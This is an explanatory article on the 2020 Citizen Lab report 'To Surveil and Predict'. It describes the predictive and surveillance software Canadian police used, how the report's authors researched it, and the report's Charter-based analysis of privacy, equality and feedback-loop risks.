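# "To Surveil and Predict": the 2020 Citizen Lab report on algorithmic policing in Canada

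## What is the report, and how was it researched?

*To Surveil and Predict*, by Robertson, Khoo and Song, is a human rights analysis of the software that Canadian police use, or might soon use, to forecast crime and automate surveillance. The Citizen Lab and the International Human Rights Program (IHRP), both at the University of Toronto, published it on 1 September 2020. The Citizen Lab is a research laboratory at the Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy, best known for investigating digital espionage. The IHRP is part of the Faculty of Law and combines advocacy with student training. Of the report's roughly 180 pages, about 30 survey what police forces had bought, built or tried, and about 80 are legal analysis. The rest is mostly background and recommendations, including a call for moratoriums on some of the tools.

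All three authors are lawyers. Kate Robertson practises criminal defence and once worked as a prosecutor in Ontario, Cynthia Khoo works on technology and human rights, and Yolanda Song is a civil litigator who volunteers as a research associate at the IHRP. Ronald Deibert, the political scientist who directs the Citizen Lab, supervised the work and reviewed it with three colleagues from the two publishing bodies. Ten outside reviewers from universities, law practices, a legal clinic, civil liberties advocacy and the AI Now Institute in New York also advised. None came from a police force or a software vendor. The MacArthur, Ford, Oak and Open Society foundations, the Sigrid Rausing Trust and the Law Foundation of Ontario funded the work.

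The expertise behind the report is mainly legal and leans towards defence work and civil liberties. This matters more for the choice of which risks to cover at most length than for facts such as a purchase date or a contract price.

### Three categories of technology

The authors use "algorithmic policing" as an umbrella term for police software that predicts crime or automates surveillance. They avoid "predictive policing" as the general label because the software produces statistical guesses. Ryan Prox, a special constable in charge of crime analytics at the Vancouver Police Department, told them the phrase was "a marketing ploy by a lot of vendors".

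Location-focused prediction forecasts where and when crime may occur. The software looks for correlations in historic police data, such as arrest records and incident reports. Vancouver's system, for example, marks small blocks of the city where a break-in is likely within a given two-hour period.

Person-focused prediction estimates how likely a given person is to commit a crime or be harmed by one. A police laboratory in Saskatoon was developing such software to identify potential victims, such as young people who might go missing.

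Algorithmic surveillance automates the collection or processing of data on people, but does not make forecasts. Citizen Lab's *Algorithmic Policing in Canada Explained* (2020) gives the example of the licence plate reader, a camera on a police car or beside a highway that scans the plates of passing vehicles and logs the date, time and place of each.

Some technologies are hard to classify. The report counts facial recognition that searches old mugshots as surveillance because it forecasts nothing, even though it reuses historic police data. It also includes forces that own software with predictive functions but have not switched those functions on, as in Calgary.

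### Police, the Charter and privacy commissioners

Anyone who wants to know what software Canadian police use has to ask each force separately, because Canada has many police forces. The federal government creates criminal offences for the whole country, but the provinces have the power to establish police, and many cities run their own force under authority the province delegates. Ontario and Quebec also have province-wide forces. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, covers areas that no municipal, provincial or First Nations force serves.

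All of these forces must obey the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that limits what police and governments may do. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence that police obtained in breach of the Charter. But Robertson and colleagues stress that courts may never examine a police method if nobody discloses it in a criminal case, or if the defendant cannot afford to challenge it.

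Privacy commissioners are independent federal or provincial officials who oversee compliance with privacy law. In 2012, for instance, British Columbia's commissioner found that Vancouver police were using facial recognition with driver's licence photos from the province's public car insurer, without consent or a judge's authorization, and ordered the practice to stop. In several provinces, commissioners also hear appeals from people whose requests for government records have failed.

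### What the authors set out to answer

"To Surveil and Predict" investigates whether Canadian law enforcement agencies were using, developing or considering algorithmic policing, and the details of any such activity. It also examines what the use of algorithmic policing means for human rights and constitutional law, and whether it risks violating them.

The researchers found relatively little public use of algorithmic policing tools in Canada, so they took what they call a "forward-looking approach" to the legal question. They analysed both the tools that Canadian forces were known to have and tools they judged to be on the horizon. They based that judgement on their own findings, on what police representatives said in public and in interviews, and on what forces in the United States and the United Kingdom already used.

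There is a good case for studying these tools early, since a government can set rules more easily before its police have signed contracts and trained staff. But it means that many of the legal conclusions concern what a tool could do if a Canadian force used it in a particular way. There was also little case law to draw on, because new technologies often raise Charter issues that nobody has yet litigated. The authors therefore reason from established principles and use international human rights law to help interpret Charter rights.

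### How they gathered evidence

In November 2018 the authors sent freedom of information (FOI) requests, which are legal requests for a public body's records, to 24 bodies. Ten were municipal police forces, seven were provincial ministries, and seven were federal departments and agencies, including the RCMP, the prison service and the parole board. The federal group also included the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, even though the authors place national security agencies outside the report's scope. The provincial and municipal bodies were all in British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan and Ontario, so Montreal's police and Quebec's provincial force received no request.

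The researchers sent the same records request to every public body they contacted. They asked for all records from 1 January 2013 to 1 November 2018, including contracts, budgets, emails and handwritten notes, that mentioned any of a long list of technologies in connection with investigating crime or with decisions about accused and convicted people. The list includes facial recognition and social media monitoring but not licence plate readers, though "automated analysis" might cover them. They also asked for anything that mentioned phrases such as "predictive policing" or "intelligence-led policing".

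Nearly every request led to a negotiation. Records officers tried to narrow the scope, asked what the researchers were looking for, or quoted fees that the report calls "often exorbitant". The researchers paid some of the smaller fees. Many requests ended up covering only more recent years, according to Citizen Lab. Miscommunication led some bodies to close files early, and several requests from November 2018 were still open when the report came out 22 months later. Some of these difficulties probably arose because the requests were so broad, since almost six years of emails mentioning algorithms is a lot of work for a records office. But narrower requests would have required knowing what to ask for, and the researchers were looking partly for tools that no force had announced.

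They also held eight formal interviews with nine people, under a protocol that the university's research ethics board approved. Four of the nine spoke for law enforcement: Prox, a representative of the Saskatoon laboratory, a member of law enforcement in Calgary, and a fourth person whose location the authors do not give. The other five were lawyers, advocates and community service workers. They included Jonathan Rudin of Aboriginal Legal Services, the journalist and activist Desmond Cole, and the Black Legal Action Centre. Nine people are too few to represent Canadian policing or the people it affects. The police interviews are most useful as sources on particular systems, though they give the force's own account. Much of the report's information on the design of Vancouver's system, for example, comes from Prox.

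On 22 March 2019 the Citizen Lab and the IHRP co-hosted a closed symposium with the Law Commission of Ontario and the Criminal Lawyers' Association on automated decisions in criminal justice. More than 60 people attended under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The symposium informed some of the report's analysis.

The remaining evidence came from desk research, which covered police board reports, meeting minutes, procurement notices, slide decks, press coverage, earlier studies and records that other people had already obtained through FOI requests. Press coverage was important because journalists revealed in early 2020, more than a year after the period that the report's own FOI requests covered, that Canadian police were using Clearview AI, a company that built a facial recognition tool from images scraped off the internet.

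### What the authors could not find out

Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their survey is incomplete. Police have a record of keeping new surveillance methods secret. The authors cite a line of cases in which prosecutors dropped charges, seemingly to avoid revealing details about devices that imitate mobile phone towers and capture data from nearby phones.

Several bodies refused to release records on grounds of privilege. Investigative privilege allows police to keep a technique confidential, but they must show in each case that they use the information for law enforcement, that the public does not already know it, and that disclosing it could help offenders defeat an investigation. The researchers did not have time to appeal the refusals to information and privacy commissioners, so nobody tested whether the claims were valid. Some forces cited commercial confidentiality, as The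 Logic reported in *Research group calls for pause on emerging use of algorithmic policing*.

A fact sheet by Robertson and colleagues, dated 29 September 2020, includes a table of which police forces had which technologies. They warn that an "x" may mean only that they found no definite evidence of use, so the table may understate what police have.

The authors also did not consult affected people directly. They write that they were not in a position to do so responsibly with vulnerable individuals, so they interviewed only professionals and recognized experts, many of whom belong to or work within Black and Indigenous communities. That is a defensible choice for a small team, but it means they did not set out to collect testimony from people whom one of these systems had flagged.

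### The Toronto request

The records requests failed most clearly in Toronto. The Toronto Police Service bought a facial recognition system in March 2018, well within the period the request covered. The request specifically included facial recognition, but the force gave the researchers no records about it.

The public learned of the Toronto police's facial recognition system in May 2019, through a report by police chief Mark Saunders to the force's oversight board. The system cost $451,718. A provincial grant for police modernization paid for it, according to Biometric Update's *Toronto police using facial recognition as Canadian government ponders rules*, and NEC America sold it, according to Herhalt (2019) in *Toronto cops using facial recognition software since March 2018*. NOW Toronto, citing Saunders's report, wrote that police ran 1,516 searches between 22 March and 31 December 2018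 against a database of 1.5 million mugshots.

The Toronto police did have relevant records. According to the Toronto Police Services Board's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2019), a staff inspector said at the board's meeting on 30 May 2019 that the force had consulted the Ministry of the Attorney General and its own legal unit on privacy, had finished a report on the matter in October 2017, and had given a copy to Ontario's privacy commissioner, who raised no further questions. This suggests that the force had not hidden its plans from the regulator. But it makes the empty response harder to understand, because a privacy report and records of a purchase of nearly half a million dollars are just the kind of documents the researchers had requested.

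Toronto's system came to light even though the FOI response did not disclose it. The search may have missed the forensic unit's files, negotiation may have narrowed the request, or someone may have decided to withhold the records. An FOI response that produces no records is therefore weak evidence that a police force has no such system, and outsiders cannot tell how many other systems remain undisclosed.

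### The public archive

Later in September 2020 the authors' institutions put the records they had received online, in Citizen Lab's *Algorithmic Policing Freedom of Information Portal*. The archive also holds letters in which public bodies list what they blacked out or withheld and the legal exemptions they relied on. Some of the records had arrived too late for the authors to use. Setting the archive, as it stood on 27 September 2020, against the list of 24 requests shows how uneven the results were:

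| Where the body sits | Bodies asked | Bodies with records in the archive | Pages of records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal | 7 | 3 | 136 |
| British Columbia | 3 | 3 | 316 |
| Alberta | 3 | 2 | 150 |
| Saskatchewan | 3 | 2 | 145 |
| Ontario | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The page counts leave out disclosure letters, which the archive lists separately. The federal total makes the request process look more productive than it was, because 123 of the 136 pages came from what Citizen Lab calls informal or "piggyback" requests, which reuse files from earlier requests. The RCMP does not appear in the archive. The largest police files are from Calgary, with 139 pages, some of them on its network analysis software, and Vancouver, with 89 pages, including a presentation to a Senate committee.

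A third of the requests went to six police forces and two ministries in Ontario, and the archive has no records from any of them. The report's findings about police in Canada's most populous province therefore had to come from interviews, the press and documents that were already public.

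## What did it find Canadian police using?

In September 2020, Robertson and colleagues could confirm the use of crime-forecasting software by only one Canadian police force, Vancouver's. Saskatoon's force was helping to build such software. Police in Calgary and Toronto owned programs that could support prediction but said they did not use them that way. Surveillance software was much more common. "To Surveil and Predict" also lists a past experiment with location-focused prediction in Edmonton.

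### Vancouver: burglary forecasts in daily use

The Vancouver Police Department built its system with academic researchers and Latitude Geographics, a mapping software company. The system is usually called GeoDASH, though according to Prox that is the name of only the map that officers see.

The Vancouver software uses the crime type, coordinates, date and time of each past break-in, as did PredPol, one of the best-known American products. Once a day, it produces 72 forecasts, six for every two-hour window from 7 a.m. to the next morning. The six forecasts mark areas where a break-in is most likely, three of them squares with 100-metre sides and three with 500-metre sides. A large square covers 25 times as much ground as a small one, so even a correct forecast for it gives a patrol much less information about where to look.

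Uniformed officers in marked cars then patrol the areas to deter burglars. According to an internal police document that Citizen Lab cites, these teams look for "suspicious activity", monitor laneways and try to identify persons of interest and known offenders who enter the area. Police may also ask neighbourhood block watches to be extra vigilant at the forecast times.

Prox was wary of what had happened in American cities, and the force put several limits on the system. The software learns only from crimes that members of the public reported. A burglary that an officer sees on patrol, for example, stays out of the data. Prox estimated that public reports make up about 90% of property-crime data, so the rule excludes little of it. He said he wanted to avoid even the perception that police bias had shaped the forecasts.

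The Downtown Eastside, a neighbourhood with many marginalized residents, is an "exclusionary zone". When a forecast falls there, the software replaces it with the area with the next-highest risk. Police had excluded no other area, but they tracked how often forecasts sent officers to other places they considered sensitive, such as South Slope, which has a large Indo-Canadian community. Police said they had found no over-representation. The forecasting unit also met the force's community policing unit every three or four months to hear about neighbourhoods it might have missed.

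Prox said officers learn in training not to treat a forecast as grounds for a street check, in which police stop someone who is not under arrest and record their details. During the pilot, the force tried to measure whether street checks were more common inside the forecast areas, but there were too few checks to compare. The rule may be hard to follow, because an officer who goes to a forecast area to look for known offenders has to leave the forecast out of any decision to stop one. Carney (2020), in *Report Calls for Moratorium on Police Use of AI to Predict Crimes*, reported that the researchers could not confirm that written policies and training supported the precautions.

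The force had also rejected person-focused prediction. Prox called it "too high risk".

### The 2016 pilot

Vancouver police tested the forecasts on residential break-ins from 1 April to 30 September 2016. They compared the number of break-ins with the monthly average for the same period in 2012 to 2015. The largest drop was 27%, in June, according to the Vancouver Police Department's *Vancouver police adopt new technology to predict property crime* (2017), which gives no figures for the other five months. The force then adopted the system for commercial break-ins as well, which the pilot had not covered.

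Other accounts of the results differ slightly. The vendor's press release, T-Net's *Latitude Geographics and VPD Release Findings on Geocortex Crime Forecasting* (2017), says property crime fell by as much as 27% "in some areas" and attributes a claim of "up to 80% accuracy" to the police chief. A Canadian Press story, rdnewsnow's *Use of predictive policing tools in Canada highlight need for federal action* (2020), says burglaries fell 20% over the first six months, but dates the launch to the end of 2016. The 20% might be the average for the whole pilot, though the dates leave that unclear.

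The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the company did not define accuracy, and "up to" describes the best result. Forecasts are also hard to score when police act on them, since a good forecast can appear wrong if a patrol deters the burglary.

The pilot could show that burglaries fell, but not why. Police did not mention a control area, which would be a similar part of the city that they policed without the forecasts. They also sent patrols to the forecast areas, and patrols may deter burglars whether software or an experienced sergeant chooses the streets.

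A University of British Columbia notice for a public talk by Prox describes the first quarter of 2016 as the worst on record for residential burglaries and the second quarter as the best. The contrast between those quarters is also poor evidence that the forecasts worked, because some fall is likely after a record peak whatever police do. But that would not explain why burglaries fell below the average of the four previous years. Something else probably changed in Vancouver that spring, and the forecasts are one possible explanation.

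Police had one informal comparison with neighbouring municipalities, where property crime was rising while Vancouver's fell, according to CTV News' *New tool promises to help Vancouver police predict property crimes*. A region-wide decline is therefore unlikely to explain Vancouver's drop, but burglars moving from Vancouver to its suburbs would produce the same pattern. Carney notes that Prox wrote his doctoral thesis on the pilot, so he both led the project and evaluated it.

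Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had already used a better design in 2012. According to RAND, an American research organization, the researchers paired up police districts and randomly chose which would receive maps of blocks at high predicted risk. The control districts ran similar operations, also on overtime, in places that had recently seen property crime, so the trial tested whether predictions added anything to ordinary hot-spot policing. There was no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. A 2015 study of field trials in Los Angeles and Kent was more favourable, but several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol. The published pilot results are therefore weak support for Vancouver's forecasts, though these studies don't prove that the forecasts failed, since the software and the city were different.

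### Saskatoon: a model in development

The Saskatchewan Police Predictive Analytics Lab is a partnership between the Saskatoon Police Service, the University of Saskatchewan and the provincial government. It began in November 2015 and works from police headquarters. Its first project is a model that identifies children and young people at risk of going missing, based on the risk factors and behaviour patterns of those who went missing before. The lab would share the results with social services, which could then offer help early.

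The model had not gone live by September 2020, but some social service agencies had tested it on their own data and given feedback, so the lab could try it without collecting their files. As far as Citizen Lab knew, the lab was using only Saskatoon's police data as of February 2020. An agreement with the province's police chiefs was due to add records from every municipal force and from the RCMP in Saskatchewan, and the lab hoped eventually to include social media data. According to Citizen Lab, the lab built the software itself so that outsiders could review it, which a vendor's trade secrets might have prevented.

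The lab expected to spend nearly $2 million on the project over two years, according to National Magazine's *Algorithmic policing in Canada*. Defence Research and Development Canada, a federal agency, provided part of the funding. A Saskatoon police spokeswoman told The Canadian Press that the work had already improved understanding of the risk factors for going missing. The university partners planned to evaluate the model after it went into use.

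"To Surveil and Predict" describes the lab's focus on potential victims as unique among the person-focused programs it examined. But the lab also intended to work on repeat and violent offenders, domestic violence, the opioid crisis and people with mental illness who had come into conflict with the criminal justice system. An error in a model of missing children might lead to an unwanted visit from a social worker, while an error in a model of violent offenders could draw police attention to someone who had done nothing to warrant it. The lab's representative told the authors that, with enough money and infrastructure, a similar project could run independently of the police as a "Community Solutions Lab".

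The lab's approach extends an existing practice called the Hub model, in which police, schools, health workers and social agencies meet to discuss people they consider at risk and try to connect each person with services within 24 to 48 hours. Canada had about 100 of these groups in 2016. "To Surveil and Predict" does not count them as algorithmic policing because it was unclear whether they used software to help assess risk, but they generate the kind of data that a model could use.

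Similar work was under way outside police forces. Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General had completed a feasibility study of software that scores defendants' risk for bail decisions. Researchers at the University of Saskatchewan were working on a machine-learning replacement for the questionnaire that Ontario uses to assess prisoners, probationers and parolees.

### Calgary: linked records and ranked networks

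Calgary police bought a licence from Palantir Technologies, an American data analysis company, for $1.4 million at the end of 2012. Palantir's Gotham software connects databases that the force used to search separately, such as dispatch calls and its main records system. An officer can look up a person and see their links to other people, addresses, vehicles, incident reports and "checkups", Calgary's term for something like street checks.

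According to a draft privacy assessment from 2014, Calgary police store details about everyone who deals with them, including victims and witnesses. These details include physical characteristics, relationships, interactions with police and "possible involved activities", as well as religious affiliation for suspects. Palantir can also take in social media, telecommunications and financial records, but a member of law enforcement in Calgary told the authors that the force used it only for certain internal files, dispatch data and the records system.

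Los Angeles police had used Palantir in a program that forecast gun-crime locations and targeted "chronic offenders". Calgary police said they used Palantir only to integrate and organize data, but they also carried out social network analysis with IBM's i2 Analyst's Notebook. Palantir links people who appear in the same recorded event, and analysts export the network to the IBM software, which ranks the central figures by several measures. "Degree" counts a person's direct links. "Closeness" reflects how few steps separate them from everyone else. "Betweenness" reflects how often they lie on the shortest path between two other people, and "eigenvector" centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected people.

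"To Surveil and Predict" classifies this analysis as surveillance. But ranking people as "key players" does more than organize data, and Robertson and colleagues point out that police can also use the technique for person-focused prediction. What a high score means depends on why someone was in the records. Unless analysts filter the data, a shopkeeper who witnesses many thefts could collect as many links as a thief.

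The force warned in its draft assessment that the system could create false associations between innocent people and criminal suspects or organizations. It proposed rules for data entry, audits of changes and a dedicated oversight body, the Palantir Platform Governance Entity, to check data quality and periodically review privacy. That body was not operating in May 2019, when the researchers held their Calgary interview. Instead, a general working group under a steering committee reviewed changes to all of the force's information systems. In response to the FOI request, the force disclosed no final policy on how staff should use Palantir.

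### Toronto: tools the force said it did not use to predict

Toronto police had worked since at least 2016 with Environics Analytics, a firm that mainly sells data services for marketing. Richard Boire, a senior vice president there, wrote in 2018 that one aim was to build models that identify high-crime areas from the previous year's crime rate and from residents' ages, incomes and types of housing. Police use the models to help decide how many officers to assign to an area over the next 12 months.

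By Boire's account, this is a slow form of location-focused prediction, with forecasts covering a year instead of two hours. Yet a law enforcement representative told the researchers that Toronto did not use algorithmic predictive policing, had no immediate plans to, and had not approached vendors. The two accounts are compatible if the representative meant short-range forecasts such as Vancouver's, or if the model never went into regular use, but "To Surveil and Predict" does not establish which.

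The force also had two IBM programs, Cognos Analytics and SPSS, which IBM marketed to police as part of a crime prediction package. Toronto said it used them for reporting and statistics. Many universities and businesses use SPSS for ordinary statistical work, so owning it is weak evidence of a plan to predict crime. The representative cited limited resources as a reason for holding back on predictive programs, and the force said it would want any such program to align with provincial or federal strategies. More money or a supportive policy could therefore change its position.

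### Facial recognition

Calgary and Toronto police used software from NEC to compare images of unknown people, including composite drawings, with their mugshot databases. Calgary also kept unidentified images and searched them again as new mugshots came in. Both forces said they treated a match as an investigative lead, not proof of identity, and neither sought a judge's authorization before a search. Federal law lets police photograph people without consent when they are charged with an indictable offence, the more serious class of crime, so these databases can include people who have not been convicted.

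Vancouver police had once searched a much broader set of faces, driver's licence photographs, but British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered them to stop in 2012. The report found no definite evidence that the force was still using facial recognition in 2020.

Clearview AI's database contained about 3 billion images from the internet, so a search could identify people who had never dealt with the police or applied for a licence. The table lists police use of Clearview alongside the forces' own systems.

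| Force | Own facial recognition system | Clearview AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calgary | In use | Tested by officers |
| Toronto | In use since 2018 | Tested by officers |
| Ottawa | Three-month pilot, ended March 2019 | Tested |
| Edmonton | Planned for late 2020 | Tested by officers |
| Peel | Planned | Tested |
| York | Planned, with $1.68 million budgeted in 2019 | None reported |
| Durham, Halton, Hamilton, Niagara | None reported | Tested |
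| RCMP | None reported | Under contract, suspended July 2020 |

Several forces at first denied using Clearview. Calgary and Edmonton police did so in February 2020, then reported within weeks that some of their officers had tested it. The explanation was that the forces had not known individual officers were using it without authorization. This is plausible, but it means that a police force can sincerely give a wrong answer about what its officers use.

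The RCMP cannot offer the same explanation, because it had a contract with Clearview. The Tyee, a British Columbia news site, found through freedom of information records that three months after signing the contract, the force denied using facial recognition on Canadians. According to Carney, the public learned the truth only after a hacker released Clearview's client list. In July 2020, after federal and provincial privacy regulators had begun to investigate, Clearview withdrew from Canada and suspended the RCMP contract indefinitely.

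### Licence plates and social media

Police used licence plate readers in at least seven provinces: Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Nova Scotia and Prince Edward Island. The software checks each plate against a preloaded database and can link the plate to the vehicle's registered owner. Ontario's privacy commissioner issued non-binding guidelines for the readers in 2017. British Columbia's commissioner compelled police in Victoria to change their system to comply with provincial privacy law.

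The RCMP had monitored social media under Project Wide Awake for at least two years before The Tyee revealed the project in March 2019, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *RCMP’s Collection of Open-Source Information Under ‘Project Wide Awake’*. The force used Social Studio, a Salesforce product, to collect and analyse public posts in bulk. Some of this work supported active investigations. The rest was a general search for signs of future crime, which is close to prediction, although "To Surveil and Predict" lists the project under surveillance. By November 2019 the RCMP had started an internal audit of whether its social media monitoring was legal.

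In April 2020, the force nevertheless invited bids for more powerful software. The tender called for a searchable database that would collect material "automatically, anonymously, and continuously" and for access to the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers do not reach. Its example data sources included Facebook, YouTube, the game World of Warcraft and the discount site Groupon.

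Calgary and Toronto police had both used Media Sonar, an Ontario product. Twitter and Instagram banned it in 2016 after the American Civil Liberties Union disclosed that the company had encouraged police to track protest hashtags such as #BlackLivesMatter. Calgary's contact said the force stopped using such software because it became less useful without access to the major platforms. The force's written policy still let officers gather "threat-related information" online but did not define the term. Toronto had also used Sysomos, a social media analysis product, and the report could not establish whether it still did.

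### The chat-room allegation

The most serious allegation in the survey has the weakest sourcing. "To Surveil and Predict" reports, from an informal consultation, that the Ontario Provincial Police (OPP) and the Waterloo Regional Police Service may have been intercepting private conversations with a tool called the ICAC Child On-line Protection System, or ICACCOPS. ICAC stands for Internet Crimes Against Children, the name of an American police task force program.

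By this account, the software scans chat rooms, keeps them open so that messages do not disappear when a conversation ends, and copies the messages into a database that police can search. It could reportedly reach password-protected rooms and two-person conversations. The OPP may have designed the tool, which American authorities now operate, and both Ontario forces had reportedly used it without a warrant. FOI requests made for the report produced no record of it at the OPP.

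Canadian police generally need a wiretap warrant to intercept private communications, and interception without lawful authority is a crime. Citizen Lab argues that software that inserts itself into a conversation in real time would probably count as interception, under a test from the Supreme Court of Canada's 2017 decision in *R v Jones*. In one Ontario case, a prosecutor reportedly conceded this but planned to argue that police didn't need a warrant because the chats were "open source", meaning publicly available. Citizen Lab replies that a password-protected conversation between two people is hardly public. Prosecutors later dropped the case, so no judge ruled on the question. The answer would depend on exactly what the software does, and perhaps on which country's police operate it.

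Other sources support part of this account. An American funding application describes ICACCOPS as a tool for investigating chat rooms, online solicitation and dark web activity. Waterloo police confirmed to CBC News that they used it, according to MobileSyrup's *Waterloo police using surveillance tech to monitor online conversations*. They said they had started ten years earlier, now used it "routinely" to investigate child exploitation and sexual abuse, and had the province's support. Their confirmation doesn't establish whether officers entered private rooms without a warrant, which is the part that could be illegal.

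### How widespread was it?

Citizen Lab concluded that algorithmic policing "does not appear to be widespread in Canada", though it did not consider the record definitive. It suggested that police and policymakers might have been cautious or might have lacked the money. It acknowledged that surveillance tools had spread further than predictive ones, and ten forces had used or tested Clearview AI alone. Citizen Lab judged that police had been cautious about predictive software but had adopted surveillance tools, especially facial recognition, with too little regard for rights.

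## Why did it conclude that these tools can violate rights?

Robertson and colleagues analyse six groups of rights that both the Charter and international law protect. The table separates what police were already doing in 2020 from what the authors feared could follow.

| Right | Charter section | Already happening | Possible use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 8 | Facial recognition, plate readers, bulk collection of social media posts | Forecasts about people that draw on social media |
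| Expression and assembly | 2 | Monitoring of protesters' posts | Identifying faces in a crowd |
| Equality | 15 | Face searches of mugshot databases, burglary forecasts | Forecasts that learn from arrests and street checks |
| Liberty | 7 and 9 | Patrols in forecast areas | Detention because of a forecast |
| Due process | 7 | Forecasts that police cannot explain | Prosecutions that depend on such forecasts |
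| Remedy | 24 | Errors in police databases | People who never learn that software flagged them |

None of these rights is absolute. Section 8 forbids only unreasonable searches, for example, and section 1 lets governments justify reasonable limits on Charter rights. Much of the argument is therefore about what reasons police need and who checks them.

### Privacy

Since *Hunter v Southam* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada has generally required police to get a judge's approval before a search and to have reasonable grounds to believe they will find evidence of a crime. This protection applies only where people can reasonably expect privacy. Police often assume that nobody can expect it on a public street or a public web page.

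Robertson and colleagues argue that people who post a photograph for friends or customers have not agreed to systematic collection by police, and that data that reveal little one by one can reveal a lot together. For example, a year of licence plate scans could show where a car's owner worships. The Supreme Court also protected anonymity in *R v Spencer* (2014), when it held that police need a judge's authorization to find out which customer is behind an internet address. On this reasoning, the RCMP's general search of social media for signs of future crime is hard to defend, even though anyone could read the posts.

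"To Surveil and Predict" also applies section 8 to new analysis of data that police already hold. Police may have taken a mugshot lawfully, but searching it automatically for years afterwards intrudes on privacy in a different way. Software can also infer religion, health or sexual orientation from records that do not mention them. This part of the privacy argument is less settled, since most section 8 cases concern how police collect information.

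A later Supreme Court ruling, *R v Bykovets* (2024), supports the report's argument. Police investigating fraudulent online purchases had obtained internet addresses from a payment company without a judge's authorization, and the court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search. The majority considered what an address could reveal when combined with other data, which is close to the report's point about aggregation. But the case did not involve material that people had chosen to publish, so it leaves the social media question open.

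### Expression and assembly

A person in a large crowd used to be fairly anonymous. Police in Toronto and Calgary could now photograph a public gathering and compare the faces with their mugshots, though Robertson and colleagues cite no instance of this. They worry about a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful protests or say less online because they expect police to be watching.

Police were already monitoring people online. The RCMP analysed posts to predict whether a crime might occur at a demonstration and decide whether to send more officers, even when the protest was peaceful. Ottawa police followed protesters' social media during demonstrations, and Toronto police reportedly monitored activity related to Black Lives Matter.

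"To Surveil and Predict" bases its evidence of a chilling effect on research such as Jonathon Penney's 2017 study, which linked online surveillance to greater caution in speech, searches and sharing. This research makes the effect plausible, but it does not show how many Canadians have stayed home from a protest because of surveillance. The report acknowledges that police have legitimate reasons to plan for large crowds, and calls for any monitoring to be necessary and proportionate.

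In a relevant English case, the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Ed Bridges had challenged the force's use of the technology, including at a peaceful protest against the arms trade. The judges relied on privacy, data protection and equality law, not on freedom of assembly, and their decision does not bind Canadian courts.

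### Equality and the feedback loop

A police practice breaches section 15 of the Charter if it creates a distinction based on a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, and perpetuates disadvantage. A claimant does not have to prove that police intended to discriminate.

Robertson and colleagues mainly argue that historic police data record police behaviour as well as crime. A street check enters a database because an officer chose to stop someone. According to a 2019 review they cite, Halifax police were six times more likely to street check Black people than white people. In each of Toronto's 72 patrol zones, police documented more young Black and brown men between 2008 and mid-2011 than lived there. Arrests are also poor evidence of crime, since prosecutors may withdraw the charges or a court may acquit. Even convictions include false guilty pleas, sometimes from people held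 without bail who want to get out of jail sooner.

An invented example shows how software can use such data. Areas A and B each have 100 offences a year, and police record offences in proportion to their patrols. A gets 60% of the patrols and B gets 40%, so police record 60 offences in A and 40 in B.

| Invented example | Area A | Area B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual offences each year | 100 | 100 |
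| Offences on record at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Next year's record if patrols follow the record, 60% to 40% | 60 | 40 |
| Next year's record if 80% of patrols go to the top-ranked area | 80 | 20 |

If police allocate patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the bias in the records persists without growing, because each year's data seem to confirm the last. If they send most patrols to the top-ranked area, a 60/40 split in recorded crime becomes 80/20 even though actual crime has not changed.

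Small real differences in crime can also produce growing differences in patrols. If A had 110 offences and B had 100, patrols that followed the latest record would shift towards A every year. A 60/40 split would become about 80/20 after ten years.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models a single officer who picks one of two regions each day by a coin toss weighted by current crime statistics, and discovers crime at that region's true rate. Ideally, a region with 30% of the crime would get 30% of the policing. *To Surveil and Predict* cites this research for the finding that the software can instead keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate.

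"To Surveil and Predict" also cites two American studies of real police data. In 2019, Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford identified nine jurisdictions that had probably trained predictive systems on data from periods of documented police misconduct. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that PredPol's algorithm would target Black people in Oakland for drug offences at about twice the rate of white people, despite similar drug use. That result came from a simulation in which, according to a news investigation on the AI Incident Database, Lum and Isaac put drug-crime data into the published algorithm and did not examine predictions that police had used.

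Later research in Chicago supports the premise that arrests partly reflect enforcement choices. The Los Angeles Times reported that when crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose there and fell in disadvantaged ones. More crime in poor areas did not always lead to more arrests. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other American cities.

### Do civilian complaints break the loop?

The invented example assumes that police discover every offence themselves, which is reasonable for drug possession but poor for burglary. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. Vancouver's forecasts used only break-ins that the public had reported.

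Suppose that residents of A report 60 of their 100 burglaries and residents of B report 40 of theirs, however many patrols they see. If police now send 80% of patrols to A, the record stays at 60/40. There is no longer a feedback loop, but the forecasts are still wrong because B has just as many burglaries as A, and B gets less protection as a result.

Unreported crime leaves plenty of room for this kind of error. Robertson and colleagues cite Statistics Canada figures showing that police learned of only 31% of victimization incidents in 2014, and about half of break-ins. Some people do not report crimes because they fear deportation or have had bad experiences with police. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated the problem in 2021 using survey data from Bogotá. In the simulation, predicted hot spots moved away from high-crime districts where few victims reported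 and towards districts where more did, so some places got too many patrols and others too few.

Patrols may also change how much people report, which could restart the loop. A member of law enforcement in Calgary told the authors that proactive work in an area brings in more calls "because we sent people there". But heavy policing could reduce reporting if it damages trust. A 2018 study by Kochel, summarized in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), found that residents' willingness to report depends more on seeing police as just and legitimate than on seeing them as effective.

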